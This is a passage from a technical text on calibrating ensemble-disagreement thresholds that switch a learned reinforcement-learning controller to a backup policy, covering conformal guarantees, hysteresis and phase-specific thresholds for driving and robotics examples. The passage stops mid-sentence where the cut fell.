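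In the intersection results, if collisions are limited to 0.5%, the best threshold is 3.0, which has the shortest crossing time of the settings that meet the limit. If the average crossing time is limited to 40 seconds, the best threshold is 2.0, which has the fewest collisions within that time. Other versions limit each type of case separately. The 2018 work on unequal and unknown costs sets one maximum for refusals in the positive class and another for those in the negative class. A truck operator could similarly allow the switch to fire on at most 0.1% of safe steps, then choose the threshold that catches the largest share of dangerous steps.

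Such limits avoid an argument about how to weigh the two kinds of error, but they still imply a weighting, which may be unreasonable. If only the five tested settings were available, a collision limit of 0.1% would force the truck to use a threshold of 1.0, adding about 11,000 seconds for each additional collision avoided. Limits can also fail when conditions change. If the backup policy may be in control for at most 2% of steps and a storm makes 5% of steps dangerous, the learned policy has to keep control in at least three-fifths of the dangerous steps. A limit on the fallback rate therefore needs a separate rule for such conditions, for example that the service stops until the storm has passed.

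## Setting the threshold from data

An operator who will accept one missed danger in twenty has to turn that limit into a threshold on disagreement, such as a variance of 4. The right threshold depends on the rewards, the strength of the priors and the particular ensemble, so the designer sets it using a calibration set, a collection of states kept out of training and used only for this purpose. The set needs states from ordinary driving to measure how often a threshold would stop the truck needlessly, and examples of danger to measure how often it would leave the learned policy in control when the backup should take over.

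### A high percentile on familiar states

A designer who has only ordinary operation to go by can proceed as follows:

1. Run the trained agent with the switch off, in new episodes from the same conditions as training.
2. Record the disagreement about the chosen action at every step.
3. Decide on what share of familiar steps the switch may fire, such as 1%.
4. Set the threshold at the matching percentile, which for 1% is the 99th.

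In their early highway study of 2020, Hoel and colleagues used an informal version of this. A 16-metre truck and trailer drove along a one-way road with three lanes and 25 cars, whose desired speeds ranged from 15 to 35 metres per second. After every 50,000 training steps, the agent drove the same 100 test episodes, and they recorded the coefficient of variation for the action it chose. After about four million steps this ratio settled near 0.01 with little spread, so they set the limit at 0.02. They then put the agent into situations that were not in its training:

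| Situation | Action | Coefficient of variation | At a limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test episodes | The chosen action | About 0.01 | Allowed |
| Car behind at 55 metres per second | Brake gently | About 0.015 | Allowed |
| Car behind at 55 metres per second | Change lanes | Just over 0.025 | Ruled out |
| Oncoming vehicle | Various | Over 0.2 | Ruled out |

The disagreement caused by the oncoming vehicle would have exceeded almost any sensible limit, but the disagreement caused by the speeding car was only slightly above 0.02. A limit of 0.03 is also well above the average for familiar episodes, but it would have let the truck change lanes in front of the speeding car. The familiar episodes give no reason to choose 0.02 over 0.03.

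In a third test, a stationary vehicle stood 300 metres ahead of the truck, and slower traffic blocked the next lane. An ordinary DQN braked too late and hit the vehicle. The ensemble also gave its highest Q-value to keeping the same speed, but the coefficient passed 0.02 as soon as the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked hard. Braking at 4 metres per second squared from 25 metres per second, it needed about 78 metres to stop.

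The percentile limits how often the agent switches to the backup policy in familiar conditions. This also caps the rate of false alarms there, which may be lower because some of those switches may be warranted. The percentile does not limit false alarms in unfamiliar but harmless states, or missed detections. The streaming study's method, which adjusted thresholds until every trigger scored the same on familiar data, has the same limitations.

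A threshold that limits alarms to 1% of steps can still interrupt most episodes. To limit the share of episodes interrupted, the designer records the highest disagreement in each test episode and sets the threshold at a percentile of those values. At the 95th percentile, the switch will fire in about 5% of familiar episodes. The switch changes what happens after it fires, but this doesn't affect the 5% rate because each episode runs as it would have in testing until the first alarm.

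Hoel and colleagues also suggest replacing the hard limit with a graded confidence, for a backup policy that can make use of one:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\text{safe}} - c_{\min}}$$

Here $c$ is the coefficient of variation for the action, $c_{\text{safe}}$ is the limit and $c_{\min}$ is the lowest level of uncertainty. With $c_{\min}$ at 0.01, gentle braking has a confidence of 0.5 and the lane change has a confidence of −0.5. Any negative confidence counts as unsafe.

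### A low quantile on critical states

To limit misses, the designer needs states in which the learned policy is known to do badly. In the power-grid study of September 2026, Zhang uses critical states, where the learned policy falls short of the optimal reference by more than a set margin:

1. Hold back a set of states, including stressed conditions, that played no part in training.
2. From each state, estimate the gap in long-run reward and the gap in the cost of broken operating limits, and keep the critical states.
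3. Compute the disagreement about the learned policy's action in each critical state.
4. Choose the share of critical states that the switch may miss, and set the threshold at that quantile. For a tolerance of 10%, a tenth of the critical states have lower disagreement than the threshold.

The two gaps in step 2 are:

$$\Delta R(s) = \max\left(0,\; J_R^{*}(s) - J_R(s)\right) \qquad \Delta C(s) = \max\left(0,\; J_C(s) - J_C^{*}(s)\right)$$

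$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the discounted totals of reward and constraint cost from state $s$ under the learned policy, and an asterisk marks the same totals for the reference. If the reference earns −16.5 from some state and the learned policy earns −19, the reward gap is 2.5. A gap of zero means the learned policy does at least as well as the reference.

Zhang's main test used a simulated low-voltage network with 907 connection points, in which each action sets 286 quantities for generators, batteries and other equipment. The critical states came from synthetic days with load surges, losses of solar output, price spikes and similar stresses. Zhang kept only states whose gaps were three times the acceptable size. Each ensemble got its own threshold because the raw values of separately trained ensembles are not comparable.

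Before testing the switch, Zhang compared disagreement with four standard novelty scores. The detection columns below show how well each score separates unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones. The area under the curve is the probability that a random unfamiliar episode scores higher than a random familiar one. The last two columns give the rank correlation between the score and the harm, which is 1 if both rank the episodes in the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated.

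| Score | Area under the curve | False alarms when detecting 95% | Correlation with reward gap | Correlation with constraint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (5 to 11 networks) | 0.971–0.986 | 5.8–7.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

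The novelty scores recognised unfamiliar episodes about as well as disagreement did, but they were nearly useless for ranking those episodes by harm. If a score is unrelated to harm, critical states are spread over its whole range, so a threshold that flags 90% of them also flags about 90% of harmless states.

Zhang measured how much the switch narrowed the gap between the learned policy and the reference in critical states. At a tolerance of 10%, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes. This removed 94.0% of the constraint-cost gap and 90.7% of the reward gap. At a tolerance of 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of the constraint-cost gap.

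Handing over three-quarters of all episodes would remove much of the gap even if they were chosen at random. If the optimiser closed the gap wherever it acted, random handovers at the same rates would remove roughly 76% of it at the stricter setting and 62% at the looser one. The disagreement signal accounts for the rest of the reduction, about 18 and 26 percentage points respectively. Zhang also ranked unfamiliar episodes by disagreement and handed over a growing share, starting with the highest. Both the chance of a high constraint cost and the 95th percentile of that cost fell as the share grew, which is evidence for the signal that doesn't depend on any one threshold.

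The procedure limits misses among states like those in the calibration set. It does not limit false alarms, so a strict tolerance may cause a high fallback rate. The threshold is also calibrated on severe cases. Disagreement tended to rise with harm in Zhang's tests, so states with moderate harm probably have lower disagreement, and the switch would miss more than 10% of them.

The result also depends on how the designer defines harm. Zhang's constraint cost adds up voltage violations and overloads with fixed weights. When the weight on voltage rose from 0.75 times to twice the weight on loading, average voltage violations fell from 0.0071 to 0.0023 of the nominal voltage, while loading violations rose from 3.2 to 9.1 percentage points. A different weighting would make different states critical. If the designer can simulate the backup policy from every calibration state, the backup is a better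 reference than an optimal policy, because the switch can only hand over to the backup.

### The miss rate for the next critical state

The operator needs to know how likely the switch is to miss the next critical state, but a quantile describes only the critical states already in the calibration set. A short argument about rankings gives this probability.

Take $n$ critical states and sort their disagreements from smallest to largest. Set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest, and switch whenever the disagreement reaches it. Suppose a new critical state is exchangeable with the others, which means that every order of the $n+1$ states is equally likely. Its disagreement is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The switch misses it only if it takes one of the lowest $k$ places, so:

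$$\Pr[\text{miss}] = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

With $n = 99$ critical states and $k = 5$, the miss probability is 5/100, or 5%. Ties in disagreement between states can only lower it. To meet a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the designer uses the largest integer $k$ that does not exceed $\varepsilon(n+1)$.

Suppose the designer has only nine critical states, with variances of 0.4, 1.1, 1.9, 2.6, 3.0, 4.2, 6.8, 11 and 17.6. A threshold of 0.4 gives a miss probability of 10%, and a threshold of 1.1 gives 20%. No threshold taken from these nine values can guarantee a miss probability of 5%, which requires at least 19 critical states. A guarantee of 0.1% requires at least 999.

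Zhang's rule uses the plain quantile without this correction. Common software would put the 10% quantile of the nine variances at 0.96, between the two lowest, so the true miss probability would be between 10% and 20%. With 99 states and a tolerance of 5%, it would be between 5% and 6%. The correction therefore matters most when there are few critical states.

The same ranking argument applies to the percentile procedure. If the threshold is set at the tenth largest disagreement among 999 familiar states, the disagreement at a new familiar state reaches it with probability 10/1,000, or 1%.

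These figures are averages over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so the true miss rate for one particular set may be higher. If the states are independent and their scores vary continuously, the true miss rate for one set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. For 99 states and $k$ = 5, it has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and one calibration set in twenty leads to a true miss rate above 9%. An operator who wants more assurance can lower $k$ to 2. The true miss rate is then below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets, but the threshold is lower and there are more false alarms.

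### Conformal prediction

The ranking argument is the simplest case of conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any numerical score into a decision with a known error rate. The score could be the variance, a Wasserstein distance or the output of a simulator. The method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The guarantee still holds if the score is poor, but there will be more false alarms.

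Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) presented an early application to warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their driver alert predicted the movements of nearby cars and used the predicted distance to them, weighted by direction, as its score. They calibrated the alert only on unsafe cases, so the guarantee applied to missed warnings. Most of their experiments used about 50 unsafe examples, and in many of them the alert fired in less than 1% of safe cases.

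They also proved that too few examples make false alarms unavoidable. With $n$ unsafe examples and a miss limit of $\varepsilon$, any warning rule that relies only on the ranking of scores, and is valid for every distribution, has a false-alarm rate of at least:

$$1 - (n+1)\,\varepsilon$$

The strictest threshold that can be set from nine critical states misses 10% of critical states. To meet a limit of 5%, the system would have to switch half the time regardless of disagreement, so it would switch in at least half of all safe states. Luo and colleagues found that for a limit of $\varepsilon$, about $1.5/\varepsilon - 1$ examples were enough in practice to keep false alarms low, which is 29 examples for a limit of 5%.

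Their analysis requires many more examples for a guarantee that holds with high confidence for one calibration set. For a miss rate limit of 5% and a confidence of 95%, their formula gives about 600. However, 59 independent critical states are enough if the threshold is set at the lowest disagreement among them. The true miss rate can then exceed 5% only if none of the 59 states is among the 5% of critical states with the lowest disagreement, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

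The average guarantee suits some users better than others. As Luo and colleagues point out, a driver who meets at most one serious danger cares about the chance that the alert misses it. A company with a large fleet also has to worry about misses that occur together, which the guarantee for each case does not rule out.

More recent work extends the guarantee from single states to whole runs. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a quadcopter's flights and stop each one when it became unsafe. They kept the last state of each stopped flight as an error state and based their score on how close a new state was to these error states. If the warning never fires during a later flight that becomes unsafe, it didn't fire at that flight's error state either. A miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$ for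 error states therefore means a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$ for whole unsafe flights.

Keeping one state per run also avoids the common mistake of counting ten consecutive seconds before the same collision as ten independent examples, which would make the calibration set look larger than it is. For the truck, the state to keep is the last one from which the backup policy could still have stopped in time. Feldman and colleagues note that a labeller can likewise mark a state several steps before the failure.

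If the learned policy fails in a share $\beta$ of runs, the share that fails without warning is at most $\varepsilon\beta$. In one simulation with obstacles that the controller could not detect, the quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 unsafe flights for calibration and $\varepsilon$ set to 20%, the limit on crashes without warning was 10.4% of flights. The quadcopter did not collide in any of 50 test flights with the warning system on, though the warning had to fire often.

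An operator can choose $\varepsilon$ by deciding how often a collision without a warning is acceptable. Without a switch, the truck collided in 10.8% of episodes in light traffic. If at most 0.5% of episodes may end in a collision without a warning, $\varepsilon$ can be 0.5/10.8, or 4.6%, and the designer needs at least 21 episodes that end in a collision.

Feldman and colleagues also compared three scores that all met the same miss limit. The best one combined distance to past failures with distance to past safe states. Distance to past safe states alone did poorly because new flights often started far from the recorded ones, which set off false alarms.

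The operator can also use the calibration set to get a graded reading, called the conformal p-value. For a state with disagreement $u$, it is one plus the number of critical states with disagreement no higher than $u$, all divided by $n+1$. If 30 of 99 critical states have disagreement no higher than the current state's, the p-value is 31/100, or 31%. At a tolerance of 5%, the truck switches whenever the p-value is above 5%. Unlike the raw variance, the p-value has the same meaning for every ensemble with its own calibration set.

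### Hazards missing from the calibration set

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which a new kind of hazard violates. Suppose that all 99 critical states involve fast cars, and that the fifth-smallest variance among them is 4. Then a car reverses across the intersection. None of the networks has trained on this, but their estimates happen to be close together, with a variance of 0.5. Because this is below 4, the truck pulls out. The 5% limit holds for fast cars but doesn't cover reversing ones, and people can't collect critical examples of a hazard they haven't thought of.

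A change in how often known hazards occur also breaks the guarantee. Suppose a threshold misses 2% of critical states with fast cars and 30% of those with reversing cars. If 90% of the calibration states involve fast cars and the rest involve reversing cars, the overall miss rate is 4.8%, which looks acceptable. In a city where the two hazards are equally common, the rate is 16%.

The designer can reduce this risk by calibrating each hazard separately. Luo and colleagues use a version of conformal prediction that gives a separate guarantee for each category of cases, and they treat all unsafe cases as one category. The designer could divide that category into fast cars, reversing cars and so on. Since the truck does not know which hazard it will face, it uses the lowest of the resulting thresholds. The miss limit then holds for every listed hazard, however often each one occurs, but each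 hazard needs its own $1/\varepsilon - 1$ examples.

When conditions have changed permanently, Luo and colleagues recommend collecting a new calibration set, which is practical because the set can be small. Retraining the policy also requires a new set, since it changes both the networks and the states in which they fail. The designer must not use the calibration states to choose between ensembles or measures of disagreement, because the one chosen will look better on those states than on new ones. Adversarial inputs violate exchangeability because an attacker designs them to mislead the networks.

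### Comparing the learned policy with the backup policy

A percentile or a quantile still compares disagreement with a fixed number. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that preset limits may suit only particular scenarios and can keep the learned policy from acting where it is better. Their early alternative uses the ensemble to estimate how likely the learned policy is to beat the backup, which they call the baseline:

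1. Train the ensemble on the backup policy's actions as well as on alternatives to them.
2. In each state, count the networks that give the learned action a higher value than the backup's action.
3. Leave the learned policy in control if this share exceeds a limit, if the learned action also has at least as high a mean value, and if both actions have had enough training in similar states.
4. Otherwise, use the backup policy.

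With $K$ networks, the share in step 2 is:

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\,Q_k(s,a_L) > Q_k(s,a_B)\,\right]$$

$a_L$ is the learned action, $a_B$ is the backup's action, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

This comparison depends on what the networks are trained to estimate. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, each training target assumes that the backup policy acts from the next step on, so the comparison tests whether taking the learned action for one step and then switching to the backup policy is better than switching immediately. If the values were exact, a system that took the learned action only when it passed this test could never do worse than its backup policy. The truck's networks assume that the learned policy continues, so comparing their values for "go" and "stop" would not give the same assurance.

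The comparison and a variance limit can give different results. In the unfamiliar state described earlier, five networks valued "go" at 9, 2, 7, −3 and 5. The variance is 17.6, so a limit of 1 triggers the switch. Suppose the networks value the backup's action at 8, 1, 6, −4 and 4. All five then rate "go" higher by 1, so the comparison leaves the learned policy in control, even though the networks disagree about how good the situation is.

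The variance can also be low when the networks disagree about which action is better. Suppose the five networks' values for "go" are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, and their values for the backup's action are 4.05, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9. The variance for "go" is only 0.006, but only two of the five networks give "go" the higher value, so a limit of 50% triggers the switch. The choice matters little here because the two actions are worth almost the same.

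Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a left turn at a simulated T-junction without traffic lights. The backup policy was a planner that generated seven candidate paths, rejected those that led to a predicted collision, and chose the best-scoring path from the rest. If none remained, it braked. The ensemble had ten networks. The reward was 1 for completing the turn and 0 for a collision or getting stuck.

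Each measurement covers 1,000 attempts by the agent as saved at one stage of training. The success rate of the combined system rose from 67.2% to 94.8% as training went on, and it was above the planner's at every stage. A learned policy without the switch did worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps. Collisions and getting stuck both count as failures, so the success rate does not show whether the remaining 5.2% were crashes or only delays.

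In one recorded turn, the variance of the learned action was 0.0073 and the car proceeded. A fifth of a second later, the variance had risen to 0.0278 and the training data contained nothing similar, so the backup policy braked almost to a standstill. The learned action would have accelerated the car to more than 5 metres per second, possibly into another car turning left. The learned policy regained control after 0.6 seconds.

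Three other states show why a raw variance limit would have been hard to set here. The variance was 0.005 for a state that appeared 431 times in training, 0.013 for one that appeared 38 times, and 0.017 for one that never appeared. The estimates were close to the true value in all three states, so a limit of 0.01 would have rejected two usable estimates.

The vote can also fail in unfamiliar states, where the networks' preferences may be close to random. If each of ten networks prefers the learned action with a probability of one half, independently of the others, at least five will prefer it 62% of the time. Requiring nine votes reduces this to 1%. But the method chooses the action with the most votes as its learned action, and with seven alternatives to the backup's action, the probability that at least one gets nine votes by luck is about 7%.

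The minimum training count in step 3 guards against this. It improved the results, but requiring more than about 80 training uses could lower the success rate again. The count depends on dividing each part of the state into ten ranges. Ten parts give ten billion combinations, far more than the 300,000 recorded frames could cover, so the count becomes less useful as the state includes more vehicles.

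Changing the required share of votes had little effect below 40%, probably because the other conditions already decided most cases. Above 40%, raising it further reduced both the use of the learned policy and the success rate. At 100%, only the backup policy acted, because no share can exceed 100%.

It is safer to treat the share of networks that prefer the backup as another score, and set its threshold on critical states as with any score in conformal prediction, than to take the limit from the cost rule. Under that rule, if the truck should switch when the chance of failure exceeds 28%, at least eight of the ten networks have to prefer the learned action for it to keep following the learned policy. But a share of votes is not a measured probability, and ten votes cannot represent a limit of 0.1%. Even as a score, the share has only eleven possible values with ten networks, so the threshold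 can be much more cautious than the operator asked for.

### Which procedure suits which data

With both familiar and critical states, the designer can check whether one threshold meets both limits. Suppose the 99th percentile of variance in familiar states is 0.9, and the fifth-smallest variance among 99 critical states is 1.1. Any threshold between the two triggers the backup policy in at most about 1% of familiar states and misses at most about 5% of critical ones. If the fifth-smallest critical variance were 0.6 instead, no threshold would meet both limits, and the designer would have to relax one or build a better ensemble.

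| Available data | Procedure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes only | High percentile of disagreement | Switches in familiar conditions | All missed detections |
| At least $1/\varepsilon - 1$ independent critical states | The $k$-th smallest disagreement | Misses of similar hazards, on average | False alarms and new hazards |
| Hundreds of critical states from a simulator | Low quantile, or a smaller $k$ for high confidence | Misses of the simulated hazards | False alarms and hazards absent from the simulator |
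| Ordinary episodes and critical states | A threshold between the two limits, if one exists | Familiar switches and similar misses | New hazards |
| Networks trained on the backup policy's actions, with training counts | Share of networks that prefer the learned action | Use of the learned policy where the estimates favour the backup | Errors that the networks share |

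## When to switch, when to switch back, and learning while the switch is on

Calibration sets a threshold for disagreement, but the truck's networks produce a new reading every second, and the readings can hover around that threshold. If the threshold is a variance of 1 and the readings are 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, a switch that uses only the latest reading changes policy every second. The truck then alternates between speeding up and braking, which neither policy would do alone.

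### Why control flickers

Measurement noise can cause this. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) describes a vehicle near the boundary between two areas that call for different actions. Noisy position measurements can place the vehicle in the wrong area, so it takes the wrong action.

The backup policy can also cause flicker by changing the state. Suppose the networks disagree because the truck is approaching an intersection unusually fast. The backup policy brakes to a more familiar speed, and the networks agree again. The learned policy then speeds up and the disagreement returns, in a cycle that better sensors would not stop.

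Rapid switching can be dangerous even between two controllers that are each safe alone. Suppose that under either controller, the distance from the desired state after $t$ steps is at most $\kappa\rho^t$ times its initial size. The factor $\kappa$ is above 1 and allows for temporary growth, while $\rho$ is below 1 and sets the rate of recovery. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the distance could grow by a factor of 2.4 in the first step. If control changes at every step, this growth could repeat indefinitely. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) prevents this with a minimum holding time of $\tau$ steps:

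$$\kappa\rho^{\tau} < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log (1/\rho)}$$

In this example the right-hand side is 4.9, so each controller has to run for at least five steps. The result holds for any sequence of requested switches, even if the trigger is noisy. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) uses data to calculate a separate minimum holding time for each pair of current and next operating modes.

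These guarantees require controllers that bring the system back towards the desired state. A learned policy may not do this in an unfamiliar state, and forcing it to keep control for five steps would block a takeover that might be urgent. The truck should therefore apply a minimum holding time only to the backup policy.

### Confirming an alarm before switching

Averaging the last few readings can reduce the effect of noise. Suppose the variance is normally 0.1, the threshold is 1 and the switch averages five readings. If the variance jumps to 3, the average passes the threshold at the second high reading. If it jumps only to 1.2, that takes five high readings. Averaging therefore responds faster to larger disagreements, but a single faulty reading of 17.6 raises the average to 3.6 and keeps it above the threshold for five steps, while the median of the five readings stays at 0.1.

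The switch can instead wait for several consecutive alarms, as Rotman and colleagues did in video streaming. Suppose a single reading causes a false alarm on 2% of safe steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given steps all produce one is:

$$0.02^3 = 0.000008$$

If false alarms are independent and each has a probability of 2%, the chance of three in a row is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. But false alarms tend to come in runs. If the chance of another false alarm right after one is 80%, the chance of three in a row is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.28%, which is 1,600 times as high.

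An episode of 100 safe steps would then contain about 0.4 runs of false alarms on average, and 64% of those runs would last at least three steps. Waiting for three alarms in a row would therefore reduce false takeovers only from 0.4 to about 0.26 per episode. The designer should count runs of three alarms in recorded episodes instead of cubing the single-step rate.

Waiting for several alarms before switching can also increase missed detections. If each dangerous step independently has a 95% chance of triggering an alarm, the first three all trigger one only 86% of the time. The designer should set the threshold using the filtered signal rather than the raw variance. Three consecutive alarms occur exactly when the lowest of the last three readings reaches the threshold, so this minimum can serve as the score in the percentile and conformal procedures. For a rule that requires eight alarms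 in ten steps, the score is the eighth-highest of the ten readings.

### The price of waiting

On the simulated highway of Hoel and colleagues, a truck travelling at 25 metres per second first sees a stopped car from 200 metres away. It needs 78 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared. Each second of delay uses up 25 metres:

| Delay before braking (s) | Distance left (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
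| 0 | 200 | Stops 122 m before the car |
| 2 | 150 | Stops 72 m before the car |
| 4 | 100 | Stops 22 m before the car |
| 5 | 75 | Hits the car at 5 m/s |
| 6 | 50 | Hits the car at 15 m/s |
| 7 | 25 | Hits the car at 21 m/s |

If $D$ is the initial distance, $v$ the speed and $b$ the braking rate, the longest safe delay is:

$$d_{\max} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2b} = 8 - 3.1 = 4.9 \text{ seconds}$$

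The total delay, including the time the brakes take to respond, has to fit within this limit. With one reading per second, waiting for three alarms takes two seconds after the first, which is safe here if the first alarm comes as soon as the car is visible. Waiting for eight takes seven seconds, so the truck hits the car. The chemistry robot of Jones and colleagues makes 50 decisions a second, so eight alarms can take as little as 0.14 seconds. A designer who copies a rule from another system therefore has to convert the rule's steps into seconds.

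Responding gently to the first alarm can make it safer to wait for confirmation. Suppose the truck brakes at 1 metre per second squared while it waits. After five seconds it is 87.5 metres from the car and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If it had kept its original speed, it could no longer have avoided the collision.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a switching rule can depend only on the current state and still earn the most reward possible while guaranteeing safety. Past readings are still useful to the truck because its measurements are noisy and disagreement is an imperfect sign of danger.

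When the designer has a model of the system, the time left to switch safely can determine how many alarms to require before switching. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes gatekeeper, a method that calculates the longest time the main policy can keep control before a certified handover to the backup. If the stopped car is the only hazard, the truck has 4.9 seconds at 200 metres and 0.9 seconds at 100 metres. It could wait for three alarms when it first sees the car, but switch after a single alarm once less than a second remains.

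The backup's actuator limits can also determine the latest moment for a switch. *Learning When to Act* (2026) predicts a safety-critical angle one step ahead and hands over to the backup when the prediction passes a limit set below the angle at which the backup would need more force than it can supply. For example, if the backup applies 50 units of force per radian and can supply at most 10, the limit has to be below 0.2 radians. After a takeover, the method updates its control command as often as it can.

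### Returning control to the learned policy

A system with hysteresis uses different thresholds for leaving the learned policy and returning to it. For example, the truck could switch to the backup when the variance reaches 1 and switch back only when it falls below 0.5. Readings that fluctuate between 0.9 and 1.1 would then cause one switch instead of many. The designer should create this gap by lowering the return threshold, because raising the threshold for leaving would increase the miss rate set during calibration.

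*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, such a gap ensures a minimum time between switches, because a signal needs time to cross it. If the variance can change by at most 0.25 per second, crossing from 1 to 0.5 takes at least two seconds. Disagreement among neural networks may change much faster. In Zhou and colleagues' left-turn experiment, the variance nearly quadrupled in a fifth of a second, so a gap alone may not prevent rapid switching.

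The switch can also require several low disagreement readings before it returns control. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) considers a data-driven controller that regains control only after the risk has been acceptable for $T$ seconds. This wait prevents rapid switching and can give the controller a better starting state. The paper proves that the system is still guaranteed to reach its goal when the wait is added.

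The following rule combines these methods for a truck that makes one decision per second:

```text
leave_at = 1.0          # variance that counts as an alarm
return_below = 0.5      # variance that counts as calm
alarms_needed = 3       # consecutive alarms before a switch
calm_needed = 3         # consecutive calm readings before a return
min_hold = 5            # minimum steps under the backup policy

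mode = LEARNED
alarms = 0, calm = 0, held = 0

at every step:
    a = action with the highest mean Q-value
    u = variance of the networks' Q-values for a
    time_left = longest safe delay before a handover, in seconds

    if mode is LEARNED:
        if u >= leave_at: alarms = alarms + 1
        else:             alarms = 0
        if alarms >= alarms_needed
           or (alarms >= 1 and time_left < 1):
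            mode = BACKUP
            held = 0, calm = 0
    else:
        held = held + 1
        if u < return_below: calm = calm + 1
        else:                calm = 0
        if held >= min_hold and calm >= calm_needed:
            mode = LEARNED
            alarms = 0

    if mode is LEARNED: take action a
    else:               take the backup policy's action
```

On the readings below, with plenty of time left, a simple threshold switches control four times. The complete rule switches it twice, but it doesn't hand control to the backup policy until two seconds after the sustained rise starts.

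| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Simple threshold | Learned | Backup | Learned | Backup | Backup | Backup | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Complete rule | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Backup | Backup | Backup | Backup | Backup | Learned |

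If braking removes the disagreement and accelerating brings it back, the truck can cycle between the backup policy and the learned one. The rule only slows this cycle, but a limit on the number of takeovers can end it. For instance, after the third takeover in an episode, the truck could stay under the backup policy and ask for help.

### Thresholds for different phases of a task

Disagreement can be normal in one phase of a task and a warning in another. Jones and colleagues found this in August 2026 with a simulated robot arm that handled laboratory glassware. When the robot lifted an object, or picked it up and placed it elsewhere, disagreement peaked during the grasp. When it inserted a vial into a rack, disagreement peaked near the end, because the vial has to line up precisely.

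A single threshold for the whole task can therefore trigger the switch mainly in the wrong phase. Suppose that in successful runs, 10% of steps are grasping steps with variances between 2 and 4, and all other steps have variances below 0.5. The 95th percentile of all the variances is then the median for the grasping steps, perhaps 3. With that threshold, the robot would switch to the backup policy in half the grasping steps, but it would not switch while carrying the object even if the variance rose to five times its normal maximum for that phase. If each phase had its own 95th-percentile threshold, the robot would switch in 5% of each phase's steps.

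Jones and colleagues allowed for uncertain grasps by requiring alarms in more than two action components, rather than by setting thresholds by phase. They also tested how many readings in a window should exceed the threshold. They compared settings by F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 when both are perfect.

Requiring one to three high readings gave a score of 0.67 on every task. A detector that flags every run gets the same score if half the runs fail, so these settings probably did little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Requiring eight high readings in a window of nine or ten steps gave the best scores, between 0.87 and 0.91, and requiring ten lowered them. A longer window delayed detection and caused more false alarms, while a shorter one was more likely to miss brief but critical periods of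 uncertainty.

The best threshold also depended on the task. The table gives success rates for an ensemble of ten networks, with the threshold set at each of three percentiles of the variance in successful runs. At a lower percentile, the agent switches to the backup policy more often.

| Task | No switch (%) | 90th percentile (%) | 95th percentile (%) | 99th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
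| Lift | 93.0 | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Pick and place | 69.0 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 86.4 |
| Insertion | 55.0 | 67.3 | 62.7 | 58.0 |

The insertion task had its best results with the strictest threshold. High disagreement and failure are both common in that task, so a threshold that treats the disagreement as normal would remove a useful warning. If failures are concentrated in one phase, the designer should calibrate that phase on failed runs as well as successful ones. Phases, like hazards, can have separate calibration sets, but the system then needs a reliable way to identify the current phase.

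The timing of the handover also matters. In the lifting task, the backup sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object. In the insertion task, the learned policy could leave a vial badly seated in the rack without triggering the switch, and the backup sometimes couldn't reset it. The switch did not reduce dropped or tilted vials in this task, although it reduced accidents in the others. Designers could set rules for each phase of a task that specify when the backup may interrupt a movement and when the robot should first release the object or finish the grasp.

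### What the agent learns from a mixture of policies

So far, the learned policy has stayed fixed while the switch operates. Hoel and colleagues trained their truck's policy in simulation, where collisions do no damage, and turned the switch on afterwards. A robot that learns on real hardware may need the switch on from the start. Its training data then come from both the learned policy and the backup policy, which affects what its Q-values mean.

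Each record has to contain the action the system actually took. Suppose the learned policy proposes "go" in front of a fast car, which would end in a collision worth −8.1. The switch fires, so the truck waits and earns 3.6. If the program stores this experience under "go", the networks learn that "go" is worth 3.6. As they come to agree on that value, the switch stops firing and the truck pulls out in front of the car.

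Correct records still leave a choice about the target. After an action with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the program can assume either that the learned policy continues alone or that the switch stays on:

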